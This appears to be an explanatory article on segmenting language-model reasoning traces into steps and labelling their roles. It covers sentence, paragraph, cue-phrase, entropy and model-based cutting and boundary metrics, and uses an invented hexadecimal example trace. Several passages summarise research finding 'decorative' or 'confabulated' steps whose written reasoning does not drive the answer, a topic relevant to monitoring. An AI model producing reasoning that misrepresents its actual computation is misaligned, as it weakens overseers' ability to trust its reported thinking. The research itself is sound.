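# Segmenting Reasoning Traces into Steps and Classifying What the Steps Do

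## Reasoning traces and the two decisions behind every step

Many current language models write a long reasoning trace before they answer a question. In step-level analysis, researchers study how models work through problems by dividing this trace into short pieces and giving each one a label, such as "planning" or "verification". They often also estimate how much each piece contributed to the answer. Some researchers want to find where a solution went wrong, while others want to monitor models for signs of misbehaviour or avoid generating text that doesn't affect the answer.

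A language model generates text in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the model runs again with that token added to its input. The input includes all the text so far, so a sentence near the start can influence an answer several thousand tokens later.

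A reasoning model is a language model trained to generate a long stretch of such text before answering. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were early examples. Developers usually produce this behaviour through reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer, or by training one model on another's worked solutions. Older language models tend to follow a single derivation and stop at the first result. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that reasoning models often produce several candidate answers and compare them before giving the final one.

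A reasoning trace is everything a model generates before its final answer. Much of the literature calls it the chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 and similar models enclose the trace in a pair of markers, so separating it from the answer takes no judgment. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for instance, analyses only the text between those markers.

A rollout is one continuation sampled from a given point. Because the sampling is random, two rollouts from the same point usually differ in wording and sometimes in their answers. A rollout that starts at the end of the question is a complete attempt; Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 of these from each of eight reasoning models. A rollout can also start in the middle of a trace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 rollouts from the start of each sentence in finished traces to see how the distribution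 of answers changed as the trace went on.

Their 20 traces, in which a mid-sized model worked on difficult mathematics problems, averaged 4,208 tokens and 144.2 sentences. A trace that long may contain a wrong turn, a correction and a calculation that repeats an earlier one, and a single label for the whole trace can't show where any of them occur. Single tokens are too small to describe usefully, because a digit or a comma has no recognisable function by itself. Testing every token also takes far more computation, since a hundred rollouts at each token of an average trace would come to about 420,000, compared with about 14,400 for a hundred at each sentence.

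Dividing reasoning traces produces large numbers of steps. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, counted 177,687 steps in 931 traces on problems from a single family of competitions. In their full dataset of 277,534 steps, people labelled 9,841 and a language model labelled the rest.

### An invented trace

A step is a contiguous piece of a trace that the analyst treats as a single unit. The trace below is invented, but its question comes from a case study by Bogdan and colleagues, in which a real model makes the same mistake at much greater length. Its sentences are numbered.

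> **Paragraph 1**
> (1) We need the number of bits in 66666 in base 16.
>
> **Paragraph 2**
> (2) Each hex digit is 4 bits, so 5 × 4 = 20.
> (3) Wait, the leading 6 is 110, not 0110.
>
> **Paragraph 3**
> (4) Let me check by converting to decimal.
> (5) 66666 in base 16 is 419,430.
> (6) 2^18 = 262,144 and 2^19 = 524,288, so it has 19 bits.
> (7) So the answer is 19.

Each digit of a hexadecimal (base 16) number corresponds to four binary digits, or bits, so a five-digit hexadecimal number has at most 20 bits. This one starts with 6, which is 0110 in four bits, and the leading zero does not count, so it has 19. A different calculation in sentence (6) gives the same result, because a number between 2^18 and 2^19 has 19 bits.

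### Where to cut and what to call each piece

Anyone describing this trace has to decide where each step ends, a decision called segmentation. Cutting at the blank lines gives three steps, and cutting at the full stops gives seven. A finer rule might also divide (6), which recalls two powers of two and then draws a conclusion from them. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping models early to save computation, reviews the methods in use and finds no agreed definition of a reasoning step in the literature, though it notes that paragraph breaks seem to be the most common choice.

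The other decision is how to label each step. A step role is the function that a label assigns to a step. Sentence (2) is a computation under almost any set of roles. Sentence (3) is harder to label because it questions a result already obtained, which makes it verification, but also gives up the answer 20, which some researchers would call backtracking. Sentence (4) could be planning, because it states what comes next, or verification, because it opens a check. Sentence (5) looks like a plain calculation when read alone and like part of a check when read right after (4).

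Where a trace is cut limits how its steps can be labelled. Paragraph 2 contains both the wrong product and the objection to it, so a single label for the paragraph has to leave one of them out. Researchers can still make the two decisions separately. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had one author cut 31 traces for the hand-labelled part of their dataset, and two annotators then labelled the same pieces independently. Any disagreement about roles was therefore about labels alone, but the exercise could not show whether a second person would have cut in the same places. Their rule for cutting also depends on the roles. A sentence is normally one step, but they divide it where its clauses do different jobs, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check."

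Kang and colleagues merge the two decisions. They identify each point where a trace reaches a candidate answer and count the text between one candidate and the next as "reflection". In the invented trace, the candidates are 20 in (2), 19 in (6) and 19 again in (7). Sentences (3) to (6) are therefore one reflection, which corrects the answer, and (7) is another, which confirms it. They do not use the words "wait" and "let me check" to identify reflections.

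Both decisions are older than language models. In the 1980s Alan Schoenfeld, a researcher in mathematics education, studied hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud while working on unfamiliar problems, and divided their work into episodes such as planning and verifying. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied his categories to traces from DeepSeek-R1. They found the traces more finely grained than the students' speech. Several paragraphs in a row might all verify an answer, while single sentences inside them planned how to verify it. So they labeled every paragraph and then, with a separate set of categories, every sentence. Paragraph 3 of the invented trace is a small example of the same difficulty.

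Linguists faced this problem with written prose. Rhetorical Structure Theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in 1988, relates the clauses of a text by function, such as when one clause gives the cause of another or elaborates on it. Lee and colleagues draw on this tradition but argue that its categories do not fit reasoning traces without changes, partly because verification hardly ever occurs in well-organised news or argumentative writing.

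### What a step announces and what it causes

A role describes how a step reads, and it takes separate evidence to show how much the step mattered to the answer. Chen and colleagues draw on accounts of human thinking for their labels, but they present the labels as descriptions of observable behaviour and make no claim about mechanisms inside the model. Bogdan and colleagues had a language model assign roles from the text of the trace, and they measured each sentence's importance separately by comparing the answers in different sets of rollouts. In their real trace on the 66666 question, the most important sentence by this measure proposes, almost in passing, to work out the decimal value. Its label is "plan generation", which seven other sentences in the printed transcript share, so the label alone doesn't identify it as the most important.

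The difference is easiest to miss with checks, because their phrasing is so recognisable. *ReflCtrl* (2025) cuts traces at blank lines and classes a piece as reflection if it contains a phrase like "Wait" or "Let me check". By that rule, paragraphs 2 and 3 of the invented trace are both reflection. The annotation instructions in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) cover any sentence that "performs or initiates" a verification, so (4) qualifies, although it contains no arithmetic and nothing has been compared yet. In both cases the label follows the announced function, the one a reader would infer from the wording.

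A model that announces a check doesn't always carry one out. Near the beginning of the real 66666 trace, the model writes "Let me check that", but it then counts the digits for the first time, multiplies by four and gets the wrong answer, 20, without checking anything. Much later, after both 20 and 19 have appeared in the trace, it writes "Wait, let me check my calculations again" and does repeat every product and sum of the decimal conversion.

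Even when the text carries out a check, the check may have no causal effect, meaning that the model would have given the same answer without it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this by slightly altering the numbers in the steps before a correct check and then making the model answer at once. In one example the answer follows the check, but in another the model answers wrongly despite the correct check directly before it. They use such interventions to compute a score for every step, and they call steps with almost no effect "decorative". On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those from Qwen3.6-35B score 0.005 or less on a scale that ends at 1. Most of these low-scoring steps are intermediate calculations, but some are checks. The researchers describe the score as an approximate probe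 that may miss some causal pathways.

Counts of what happens after a first answer support the same conclusion. Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections left the candidate answer unchanged, and that for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. But an unchanged answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a check that confirms a correct result has nothing to change, and these counts do not show what the model would have answered if the check had come out differently.

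In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal state to estimate, after each step, the probability it gave to the correct answer. They picked out steps during which this estimate hardly changed and the written trace was out of line with it. Across 314 cases, the answer the model had committed to never changed during such a step, but this is nearly guaranteed by how they chose the steps. Their other test is more informative. When they replaced the text of these steps with different text, final accuracy stayed practically the same. They call the steps "confabulated", but add that the word describes a pattern in time and is not a strong claim that the steps do no computational work.

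Phrases of doubt can reflect changes in a model's internal state. Boppana and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict its final answer from an unfinished trace. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes had less of a lead over the text. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes also registered a large shift in confidence. This link holds for whole responses, but a step label would need the shift to come at the same step as the phrase, and the researchers could not consistently establish that it did.

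Lee and colleagues separate checks on a finished answer from checks on a step just written. Their traces averaged 19.1 checks on a step just written and 6.1 on a finished answer. When a check on a step just written explicitly corrected something, the share of correct statements, as judged by a language model, rose from 64% before the correction to 84% after it. Kang and colleagues counted only what follows a first candidate answer, so their figures leave out all earlier corrections, and the two results can both be right.

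The invented trace has some of each. Sentence (3) corrects an error in the sentence before it, and the answer 19 already follows from the correction. Sentences (4) to (6) introduce a check and carry it out in full, but a model that had reached (3) might have answered 19 without it. Testing whether the check affects the answer would require rollouts from a real model, some starting before (4) and some after it.

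## Cutting a trace by tokens, sentences and paragraphs

To start rollouts just before sentence (4) of the invented trace, a program has to find where that sentence begins. The method that uses the least compute is to cut at certain characters, such as every full stop or every blank line. This rule makes the same cuts on every run, but because it ignores what the text means, it can cut a number at its decimal point or split one idea at the blank line above an equation.

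### Tokens and fixed-length windows

An analyst who treats each token as a step has no cuts to choose, because the model's tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, has already made them. Some tokenizers make every digit a token and others group digits in threes, so the number 419,430 is seven tokens or three, counting the comma, and the invented trace is roughly 130 tokens or 100. *RREDCoT* (2026) rejects single tokens as steps because its algorithm, which divides the reward for an answer among the parts of a trace, would need thousands of evaluations per trace.

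Grouping every *n* tokens into a step reduces the number of steps and makes every step except the last the same length. With 29-token windows, the invented trace splits into four or five steps, depending on the tokenizer. The first cut falls inside sentence (2), in or just before the multiplication 5 × 4 = 20.

Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, tested fixed windows by inserting a marker into text at regular intervals to see whether models would then answer more accurately. On grade-school arithmetic and reading comprehension, a marker every 4 or 8 tokens lowered accuracy. The best fixed intervals were 32 to 64 tokens, but markers at the ends of sentences worked better. Most sentences in their data are also 32 to 64 tokens long, so fixed windows may have helped most when they were close to sentence length. However, the experiment measured what helps a model write an answer, and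 a good unit for analysis could be a different size.

### Sentences

Sentence splitting cuts the trace into pieces that end in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. It works on the invented trace, which contains no decimals, abbreviations or lists. The table below shows two simple rules applied to short invented examples that do contain them. One rule cuts after every end mark, and the other cuts only where a space or line break follows the mark.

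| Material | Text | Pieces, cutting at every end mark | Pieces, cutting only before a space or line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal | It is about 18.68. | 2 | 1 |
| Abbreviation | Dr. Fu has 12 cards. | 2 | 2 |
| Formula | 5! = 120 is the total. | 2 | 2 |
| Numbered list | 1. Convert to decimal. 2. Count the bits. | 4 | 4 |
| Code | x = math.sqrt(2), with print(x) on the next line | 2, with a cut after "math." | 1, with both lines together |
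| One-word sentence | Wait. The leading 6 is 110. | 2 | 2 |

Splitting only when a space follows the end mark keeps the decimal whole, but "Dr.", "5!" and each list number become separate steps. Many splitters therefore also keep a list of abbreviations. According to its documentation, the text-splitting module *LangExtract.Chunker* ends a sentence at an end mark unless the mark and the word before it form a known abbreviation. It also starts a new sentence at a line break, unless the next line begins with a lowercase letter. The two lines of code in the table would still stay together, because "print" begins with a lowercase letter.

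An abbreviation list can cause errors too. In "Is 91 prime? No. 7 divides it.", a splitter that treats "No." as short for "number" will join the answer to the reason for it. Liu and colleagues found sentence boundaries with a neural network of about 300 million parameters instead of hand-written rules. They don't say whether a rule-based splitter would have worked as well.

To run a model from the start of a sentence, researchers also have to match sentences to tokens. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a cut between two characters may fall inside a token. *Sentences*, a software package for analyses like those in *Thought Anchors*, handles this by returning the range of tokens that each sentence occupies.

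One-word sentences are a problem even for a perfect sentence splitter. "Wait." is a complete sentence, but a reader needs the next one to learn what the objection is. If the model had typed a full stop instead of a comma after "Wait" in sentence (3) of the invented trace, the trace would have eight steps instead of seven, with the same reasoning. In the label definitions that Bogdan and colleagues use, the example of self-checking works out the area of a circle and then adds "Correct." as a separate sentence. Splitting strictly by sentence would put the verdict in a different step from the calculation it refers to.

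### Why Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences

Bogdan and colleagues split traces into sentences, a unit between the token and the paragraph. They argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and, citing earlier studies, that sentences often coincide with the steps a language model picks out of a trace. They consider paragraphs more likely to combine several steps. The sentences in their traces averaged about 29 tokens.

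The survey of step definitions in *TRACES* favours paragraphs. It sorts existing methods into four groups:

- cutting by token or by sentence
- cutting by paragraph
- cutting while the model writes, either at special markers that a prompt tells it to produce or at points where it is uncertain
- asking a language model to divide the text

It objects to tokens and sentences because a step in a hard mathematics problem usually takes several sentences. It prefers paragraph breaks because many models produce them without being told to and other researchers already use them. Wide use makes results easier to compare, but it isn't evidence that the breaks fall between steps.

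The case study by Bogdan and colleagues gives the objection to sentences some support. In the real trace on the 66666 question, the model prepares a formula for the decimal value in sentences 13 to 19 and works it out in sentences 20 to 33. Someone who considers that calculation one step would have to join 14 sentences, as Bogdan and colleagues do in their flowchart, which groups sentences into larger chunks. A practical reason to start with sentences is that an analyst can combine them later, but can't separate two steps inside a paragraph without cutting and labelling it again.

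A model's internal behaviour could in principle show whether sentence boundaries affect the model's processing as well as helping its readers. Using the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Liu and colleagues measured the attention from the last token of each sentence to the markers they had added. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes a new one. The markers received far more attention than the average token and more than ordinary full stops and line breaks.

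The models in this study had learned to use the added markers, either through finetuning or from examples in the prompt, so the finding doesn't show that a full stop has the same role in an unmodified reasoning model. Heavy attention is also weak evidence of influence because attention weights do not necessarily reflect causal links, as Bogdan and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that position matters. Markers at random positions improved accuracy a little, and the same number at sentence boundaries improved it more.

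### Line breaks and the format of PRM800K

Cutting a trace at every line break makes each line a step. This practice owes much to an OpenAI project on reward models, which score solutions so that a program can choose the best one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared reward models trained only on whether the final answer is right with ones trained on whether each step is right. People had to grade individual steps to train the second kind, so the solutions needed clear divisions.

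Lightman and colleagues solved this by changing how the solutions were written. They sampled solutions to problems from the MATH training set, kept those that reached the correct answer, and finetuned a model on them so that it would write one step per line. The finetuning was meant to teach only the format. Human labellers then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The reward model makes its prediction after the last token of each step, so the line breaks also determine where it gives a score. It picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2% of the test problems.

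OpenAI released the data, and other projects built on it. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework for training reasoning models, combined PRM800K with two similar datasets and put a run of newlines at the end of every step to mark where its reward model should give a score. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) cuts traces at blank lines, citing Lightman and colleagues, and reports that its findings hold under other ways of cutting.

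Citing PRM800K overstates the precedent for treating line breaks as step boundaries in these traces. PRM800K's solutions came from a model trained to separate steps with line breaks. Gwak and colleagues used traces from existing models such as Qwen3-8B, without any such training, so they are assuming that the breaks match the steps.

To study failures, *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) split DeepSeek-R1's traces from wrong answers to matrix-rank problems at single line breaks and had another model label each piece as conjecture, computation or other. As the problems grew harder, the share of tokens in computation fell from about 65% to below 40%. Counting tokens instead of pieces keeps many short lines from dominating the result. However, a line that contains both a guess and a calculation gets only one label, and a matrix written row by row is split into one piece per row.

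The invented trace is shown here with one sentence per line. The rule gives seven steps if those line breaks are part of the trace, and three if only the paragraph breaks are.

### Blank lines

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) has several models look for defects in a trace and cite the step where each one occurs. It reports that the vast majority of earlier work cuts traces at every blank line. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same rule because reasoning models seem to produce blank lines on their own.

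Models use blank lines differently. *StepWiser* (2025) shows a model that tends to put them before and after an equation, and splitting there leaves fragments with too little information to judge on their own. Other models use single line breaks or few breaks of any kind, which makes the steps very long. If single line breaks separated the paragraphs of the invented trace, the blank-line rule would return one step instead of three.

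*TRACES* shows how much steps vary in practice. On GSM8K, the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 40 steps of about 46 tokens, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14 steps of about 37 tokens. QwQ-32B took more steps mostly because its traces were longer, but its steps were also about a quarter longer. The distilled model's average step length ranged from 28 tokens on AIME competition problems to 39 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

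On MATH problems, its steps averaged 34 tokens. Bogdan and colleagues found an average of 29 tokens per sentence with the same model on a harder selection of problems. Paragraphs in these traces may therefore be only slightly longer than sentences on average, although some contain several sentences and others only an equation.

Several papers modify the blank-line rule. *Reasoning Jury* cuts only where a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before the blank line, which helps with code and long algebraic derivations. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) splits long paragraphs at sentence boundaries next to words such as "So" and "Wait", then joins any piece of fewer than 12 words to the step before it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* limits a trace to 100 steps to save computation. In a trace with 140 steps, 60 stay as they are and the other 80 are joined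 in pairs. In a trace with 469 steps, the average for the distilled model on AIME, each joined step would contain four or five paragraphs.

To see how layout affects these rules, suppose the model had kept every word of the invented trace the same but put "5 × 4 = 20." on its own line, with a blank line above and below it.

| Rule | Steps in the original layout | Steps with the equation on its own line |
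|---|---|---|
| Every blank line | 3 | 5 |
| Blank line after an end mark | 3 | 4 |
| Blank lines, with pieces under 12 words joined to the step before | 3 | 2 |
| End mark followed by a space or line break | 7 | 7 |

Joining short pieces reduces the count to two because everything in paragraph 2 is now short enough to join the restated question in paragraph 1. The eight-word objection in sentence (3) ends up in the same step as the error it corrects. Requiring an end mark prevents the cut between "so" and the equation, but if the model had also left out the full stop after 20, the objection would again be in the same step as the calculation. Sentence splitting gives seven steps in both layouts and would give six without that full stop.

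## Cutting a trace by meaning, cue phrases and model uncertainty

Many blank lines in a trace fall in the middle of an idea. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) had three language models vote on whether the meaning changed at 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces. They found a change at 33.5% of the blank lines in one collection and 28.0% in the other. When they compared the start of a paragraph with its end, they found a change in only 2.5% and 1.0%. By this measure, paragraphs seldom combine two ideas, but about two thirds of the blank lines between them split a single idea. The models could only choose between "continuation" and "transition", though, and a paragraph can stay on one topic while it moves from a calculation to an objection, as paragraph 2 of the invented trace does.

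Researchers cut a trace by meaning using lists of cue phrases, a language model that reads the trace, or the probabilities assigned by the model that wrote it.

### Cue phrases

Cue-phrase segmentation starts a new step at expressions such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often come at a change of direction. The idea is older than reasoning models. Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty (1999), in *Statistical Models for Text Segmentation*, trained a program on text with known boundaries, and one of the things it learned was which words tend to occur near them. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, wrote their list in advance. Their procedure has five stages:

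1. The model solves a problem once, always taking its most probable next token.
2. A program cuts the trace just before each listed phrase, so that the phrase opens the new piece. A trace without any of the phrases stays whole.
3. For each piece, the program keeps the trace up to the end of that piece and has the same model continue from there to an answer.
4. Another model extracts the answer from each continuation.
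5. The program picks the most frequent answer. If there is a tie, it picks the one that appeared earliest.

They call the pieces "subthoughts". If the list contained "Wait" and "Let me", the invented trace would have three subthoughts, made up of sentences (1) and (2), sentence (3), and sentences (4) to (7). The first continuation would start right after the model wrote 20, the second after the objection, and the third after the whole trace.

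Hammoud and colleagues tested seven open models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each. The most frequent answer among the continuations was usually right at least as often as the original answer. The largest gains were four problems (13.33 percentage points) on AIME 2024 and three problems (10 points) on AIME 2025. Two combinations of model and method lost accuracy, one by two problems and the other by one. The continuations also agreed more when the original answer was right. The researchers measured agreement with entropy, which is zero if every continuation gives the same answer and one bit if they split equally between two answers.

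These results show that continuations from the middle of a trace contain useful information, but they don't show that cue phrases are good places to cut. Continuations from evenly spaced points might have done as well. The choice of phrases also affects the vote, because a stretch with many "Wait"s produces many continuations and a long calculation without one produces none.

The number of steps depends heavily on the list of cue phrases. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), which looks for the parts of a trace most worth training on, leaves out words that models use out of habit. Using a longer list from earlier work raised the average from 22.5 segments per trace to 33.5, and training on these finer segments gave higher accuracy and shorter answers. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the traces, which came from strong models and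 contained little filler, so the longer list may not help elsewhere. Habits also differ between models, and *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) adapts its list to each model family according to how often the phrases occur.

A cue phrase can mark a good boundary even when it misdescribes what follows. Near the start of the real 66666 trace, "Let me check that" introduces the model's first calculation. A cut there separates two activities, although neither is a check. A missed boundary is harder to fix than a misleading cue, since a model can change direction without using any phrase on the list.

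### Language models that place the cuts

A language model can use the whole context to decide where a step ends. For *StepWiser*, the researchers prompted one with three rules:

- **Unified purpose:** each chunk has one objective, such as setting up an equation, completing a self-contained calculation or stating a conclusion.
- **Logical cohesion:** the lines of a chunk form a continuous line of reasoning, and a new chunk begins as soon as the focus shifts.
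- **Clear transition:** a new chunk begins when the work enters a new phase, for example when the model goes from solving for a variable to verifying the answer.

They then trained a model to segment its own output. The original model wrote a set of solutions, and a language model put tags around the chunks according to the rules, with instructions to leave the text unchanged. The researchers finetuned the original model on the tagged solutions, so it now writes the tags as it reasons. They report that the finetuning did not make it worse at solving problems. In their example, the rules keep a passage as one chunk where blank lines had divided it into five pieces.

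Larger chunks also save computation. The StepWiser model judges chunks by reasoning about them in writing. To label its training chunks, the researchers sample rollouts and check how often they reach the right answer, so each extra boundary requires another set of rollouts.

The rules still leave room for judgment, and a careful reader could divide the invented trace into two, three or four chunks. Under the third rule, a cut clearly belongs before (4), where the model begins a check. Sentence (3) could belong with the calculation it corrects, or be a separate chunk because its purpose is to object. Sentence (7) could end the check or stand alone as a conclusion.

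Finetuning also limits what researchers can learn from this method about existing models, because StepWiser's chunks, like the solutions in PRM800K, come from a model that has learned to mark its steps. A researcher with traces from an unmodified model needs a separate segmenter, which might drop a repeated sentence or tidy up an equation while copying the text. The segmentation prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires the pieces to join into exactly the original trace, which a program can check by comparing the two texts. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) uses software that feeds the original trace to a model and lets it decide only where to insert step markers, so the model cannot alter the text.

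Neither safeguard makes the boundaries correct or repeatable. *Reasoning Jury* considers segmenting traces with a strong language model, but says a specialised segmentation model would be ideal and splits them at blank lines in the meantime.

Lee and colleagues use a clause-level rule that splits "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a result and a plan to check it. To apply the rule to many traces, they gave a language model definitions and examples of where to cut and where not to.

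Because the rule depends on function, changing the set of roles can move the cuts. Lee and colleagues use separate roles for recalling a fact and drawing an inference. Sentence (2) of the invented trace recalls that a hexadecimal digit is four bits and then multiplies. Sentence (6) recalls two powers of two and then concludes that the number has 19 bits. Splitting both sentences would give nine steps. A scheme with one role for both recall and inference would leave the seven sentences as they are.

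### Cutting where the model is uncertain

A model assigns a probability to every token in the trace it writes. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) treat the probability of the sampled token as the model's confidence and cut the trace wherever it falls below a threshold. They wanted better steps for training reward models, because previous work had mostly cut traces at line breaks or after a fixed number of tokens.

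They sampled 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH, removed duplicates, recorded the confidence at every token, and set the threshold so that 2% of tokens fell below it. They took the 2% from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which they cite for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking. That is a weak reason to choose a threshold for a language model, but it produces steps of a reasonable size. The average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' data has 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences, and would have about 84 cuts. The invented trace would have two or three, but the 2% is a rate across the whole sample, so any single trace could have many more cuts or none.

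The paper is inconsistent about whether to cut before or after the uncertain token. One passage suggests that the token may start a new step, but the next defines each step as ending with it. If the model was unsure about the 20 in "5 × 4 = 20.", the first version would separate the multiplication from its result, while the second would keep them together and start the next step with the full stop.

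Liu, Lu and colleagues also counted which kinds of tokens fell below the threshold in solutions from a Mistral-based model and a Llama-based model.

| Type of token | Mistral: share of all tokens | Mistral: share of low-confidence tokens | Llama: share of all tokens | Llama: share of low-confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 20.51% | 29.00% | 20.99% | 23.48% |
| Mathematical formulas | 3.85% | 21.03% | 3.70% | 20.24% |
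| Punctuation | 26.92% | 4.61% | 28.40% | 14.91% |
| Line breaks | 3.85% | 2.70% | 2.47% | 6.69% |

Formulas are more than five times as common among the low-confidence tokens as in the text overall, while conjunctions are only slightly more common. Confidence at line breaks differs between models. Among these tokens, line breaks are less common than expected for the Mistral model but nearly three times as common as expected for the Llama model.

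The reward models trained on these steps worked fairly well. When one of them helped the Mistral model choose its tokens at uncertain points, accuracy rose from 77.10% to 79.53% on GSM8K and from 25.00% to 28.60% on 500 MATH problems. The researchers also had two reward models pick the best of 64 solutions, scoring each solution either at its uncertain tokens or at five random positions. One model picked a correct solution 90.45% of the time with uncertain tokens and 90.22% with random positions, while the other did better with random positions, at 86.96% against 85.82%. Liu, Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that their reward models generalise well. It also means that, once a reward model is trained, scoring a solution at uncertain tokens is no better than scoring it at random ones.

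Later methods mostly use the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over several tokens. Entropy can be low even when the model's confidence in the sampled token is low. If a model gives one token a probability of 97% and another 3%, sampling will occasionally produce the unlikely one, with a confidence of only 0.03. The entropy is about 0.19 bits, compared with one bit for an even choice between two tokens. AdaptiveStep would probably cut there, but a rule based on entropy probably would not.

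Two methods also control the spacing of the cuts. *PRPO* (2026), a method for training models with rewards for individual steps, cuts at a fixed number of entropy peaks that are at least a set number of tokens apart. *EntroCoT* (2026) divides a trace into early, middle and late parts of equal length and chooses high-entropy points that are well spread out.

Without such limits, high-entropy tokens can be very close together. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tried cutting at every token above an entropy threshold, but the steps were so short that the paper imposed a minimum length of 200. Its own method cuts at blank lines instead, to keep whole paragraphs together.

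### Whether an uncertain token begins a new idea

A model can be uncertain about wording, names or digits while continuing the same thought, so entropy peaks are less reliable as semantic boundaries than PRPO claims. For example, it may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities even though both lead to the same next sentence. It can also begin a new activity with a stock phrase that is almost certain. *TRACES* criticises entropy-based cuts for often splitting equations and for requiring access to a model's internals. In AdaptiveStep, about a fifth of low-confidence tokens are in formulas, which supports the point about equations.

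Code provides some evidence on the other side. Liu, Lu and colleagues found that 80% of the low-confidence tokens in programming solutions were in comments, only slightly more than comments' 74% share of all tokens in their table. Of the comments they analysed at these low-confidence points, 91% planned the lines that followed.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) examined paragraph breaks in incorrect solutions to AIME problems. The breaks take up only 2% to 3% of positions, but 18% to 35% of the most uncertain positions are within two tokens of one. That range includes up to five positions per break, or about 10% to 15% of the trace. Uncertain positions are therefore concentrated near paragraph breaks, but less strongly than the first comparison suggests, and most are elsewhere. This is compatible with AdaptiveStep's low figure for line breaks in the Mistral solutions, since a model may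 predict the end of a paragraph with high confidence and the start of the next with low confidence.

*ARES* (2025), which rewards a model for exploring, deals with the objection by counting a token only if its entropy is in the top 5% of the batch and it is on a fixed list of transition words, such as "but", "however" and "therefore", that excludes digits. If used to cut traces, this rule would avoid most splits inside equations, but like any list of cue phrases it would miss transitions that use other words.

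How much the objection matters depends on what the steps are for. A cut inside an equation can be useful for a reward model if the reasoning model might have gone wrong there. But it can make the steps harder to classify by what they do. If the cut falls before the 20 in sentence (2), the next step contains a result followed by the objection to it, and no single role describes both.

### Comparing two segmentations

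To compare two segmentations of the same trace, researchers treat one as the reference and measure how closely the second one's boundaries match it. Precision is the share of the second segmentation's boundaries that are also in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's boundaries that are also in the second segmentation. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

The paragraph breaks in the invented trace fall after sentences 1 and 3. Cutting before "Wait" and "Let me" puts boundaries after sentences 2 and 3. If the paragraph breaks are the reference, one of the two cue-phrase boundaries is correct, so precision is 1/2. Cutting at the cue phrases recovers one of the two paragraph breaks, so recall is also 1/2. These scores leave out the end of the trace, which *Text Segmentation by Cross Segment Attention* (2020) excludes because every method gets it right. Including it would raise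 both scores to 2/3.

Exact matching treats a boundary that is one sentence off as a complete miss. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) considers this unsuitable because near misses are common and often reflect a difficult text more than a careless annotator. One remedy is to allow a tolerance, as in *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* (2026), which looks for places where a text switches between human and machine writing. It accepts a boundary within one unit of the reference and lets each boundary match only once. With a tolerance of one sentence, the cue-phrase boundary after sentence 2 matches the paragraph boundary after sentence 1, and precision and recall both rise to 1. If a boundary could match more than once, a single boundary after sentence 2 would count as finding both paragraph boundaries.

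A tolerance of one sentence is generous when steps are this short. Five of the 15 ways to place two boundaries among seven sentences get a perfect score. The tolerance also hides the most interesting difference between these two segmentations, which is whether the objection in sentence (3) belongs to the same step as the error. One sentence may be a whole step in a reasoning trace, whereas in a news article it may be a small part of a long section.

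Window-based measures give partial credit for near misses in another way. The best known is Pk, which Beeferman and colleagues introduced. It is the share of sentence pairs, *k* places apart, that are in the same step in one segmentation but in different steps in the other, so lower is better. The usual *k* is half the average length of a reference step. In the invented trace the average is 7/3 sentences, so *k* rounds to 1.

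Pevzner and Hearst showed in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation* that Pk penalises missing boundaries more than extra ones. Their replacement, WindowDiff, counts the boundaries between the two sentences in each segmentation and records an error when the counts differ. When *k* is 1, at most one boundary can fall between the sentences, so the two measures are identical. The table compares three segmentations with the paragraphs, and includes a *k* of 2 to show how the measures differ.

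| Segmentation | Exact precision | Exact recall | Pk and WindowDiff, *k* = 1 | Pk, *k* = 2 | WindowDiff, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
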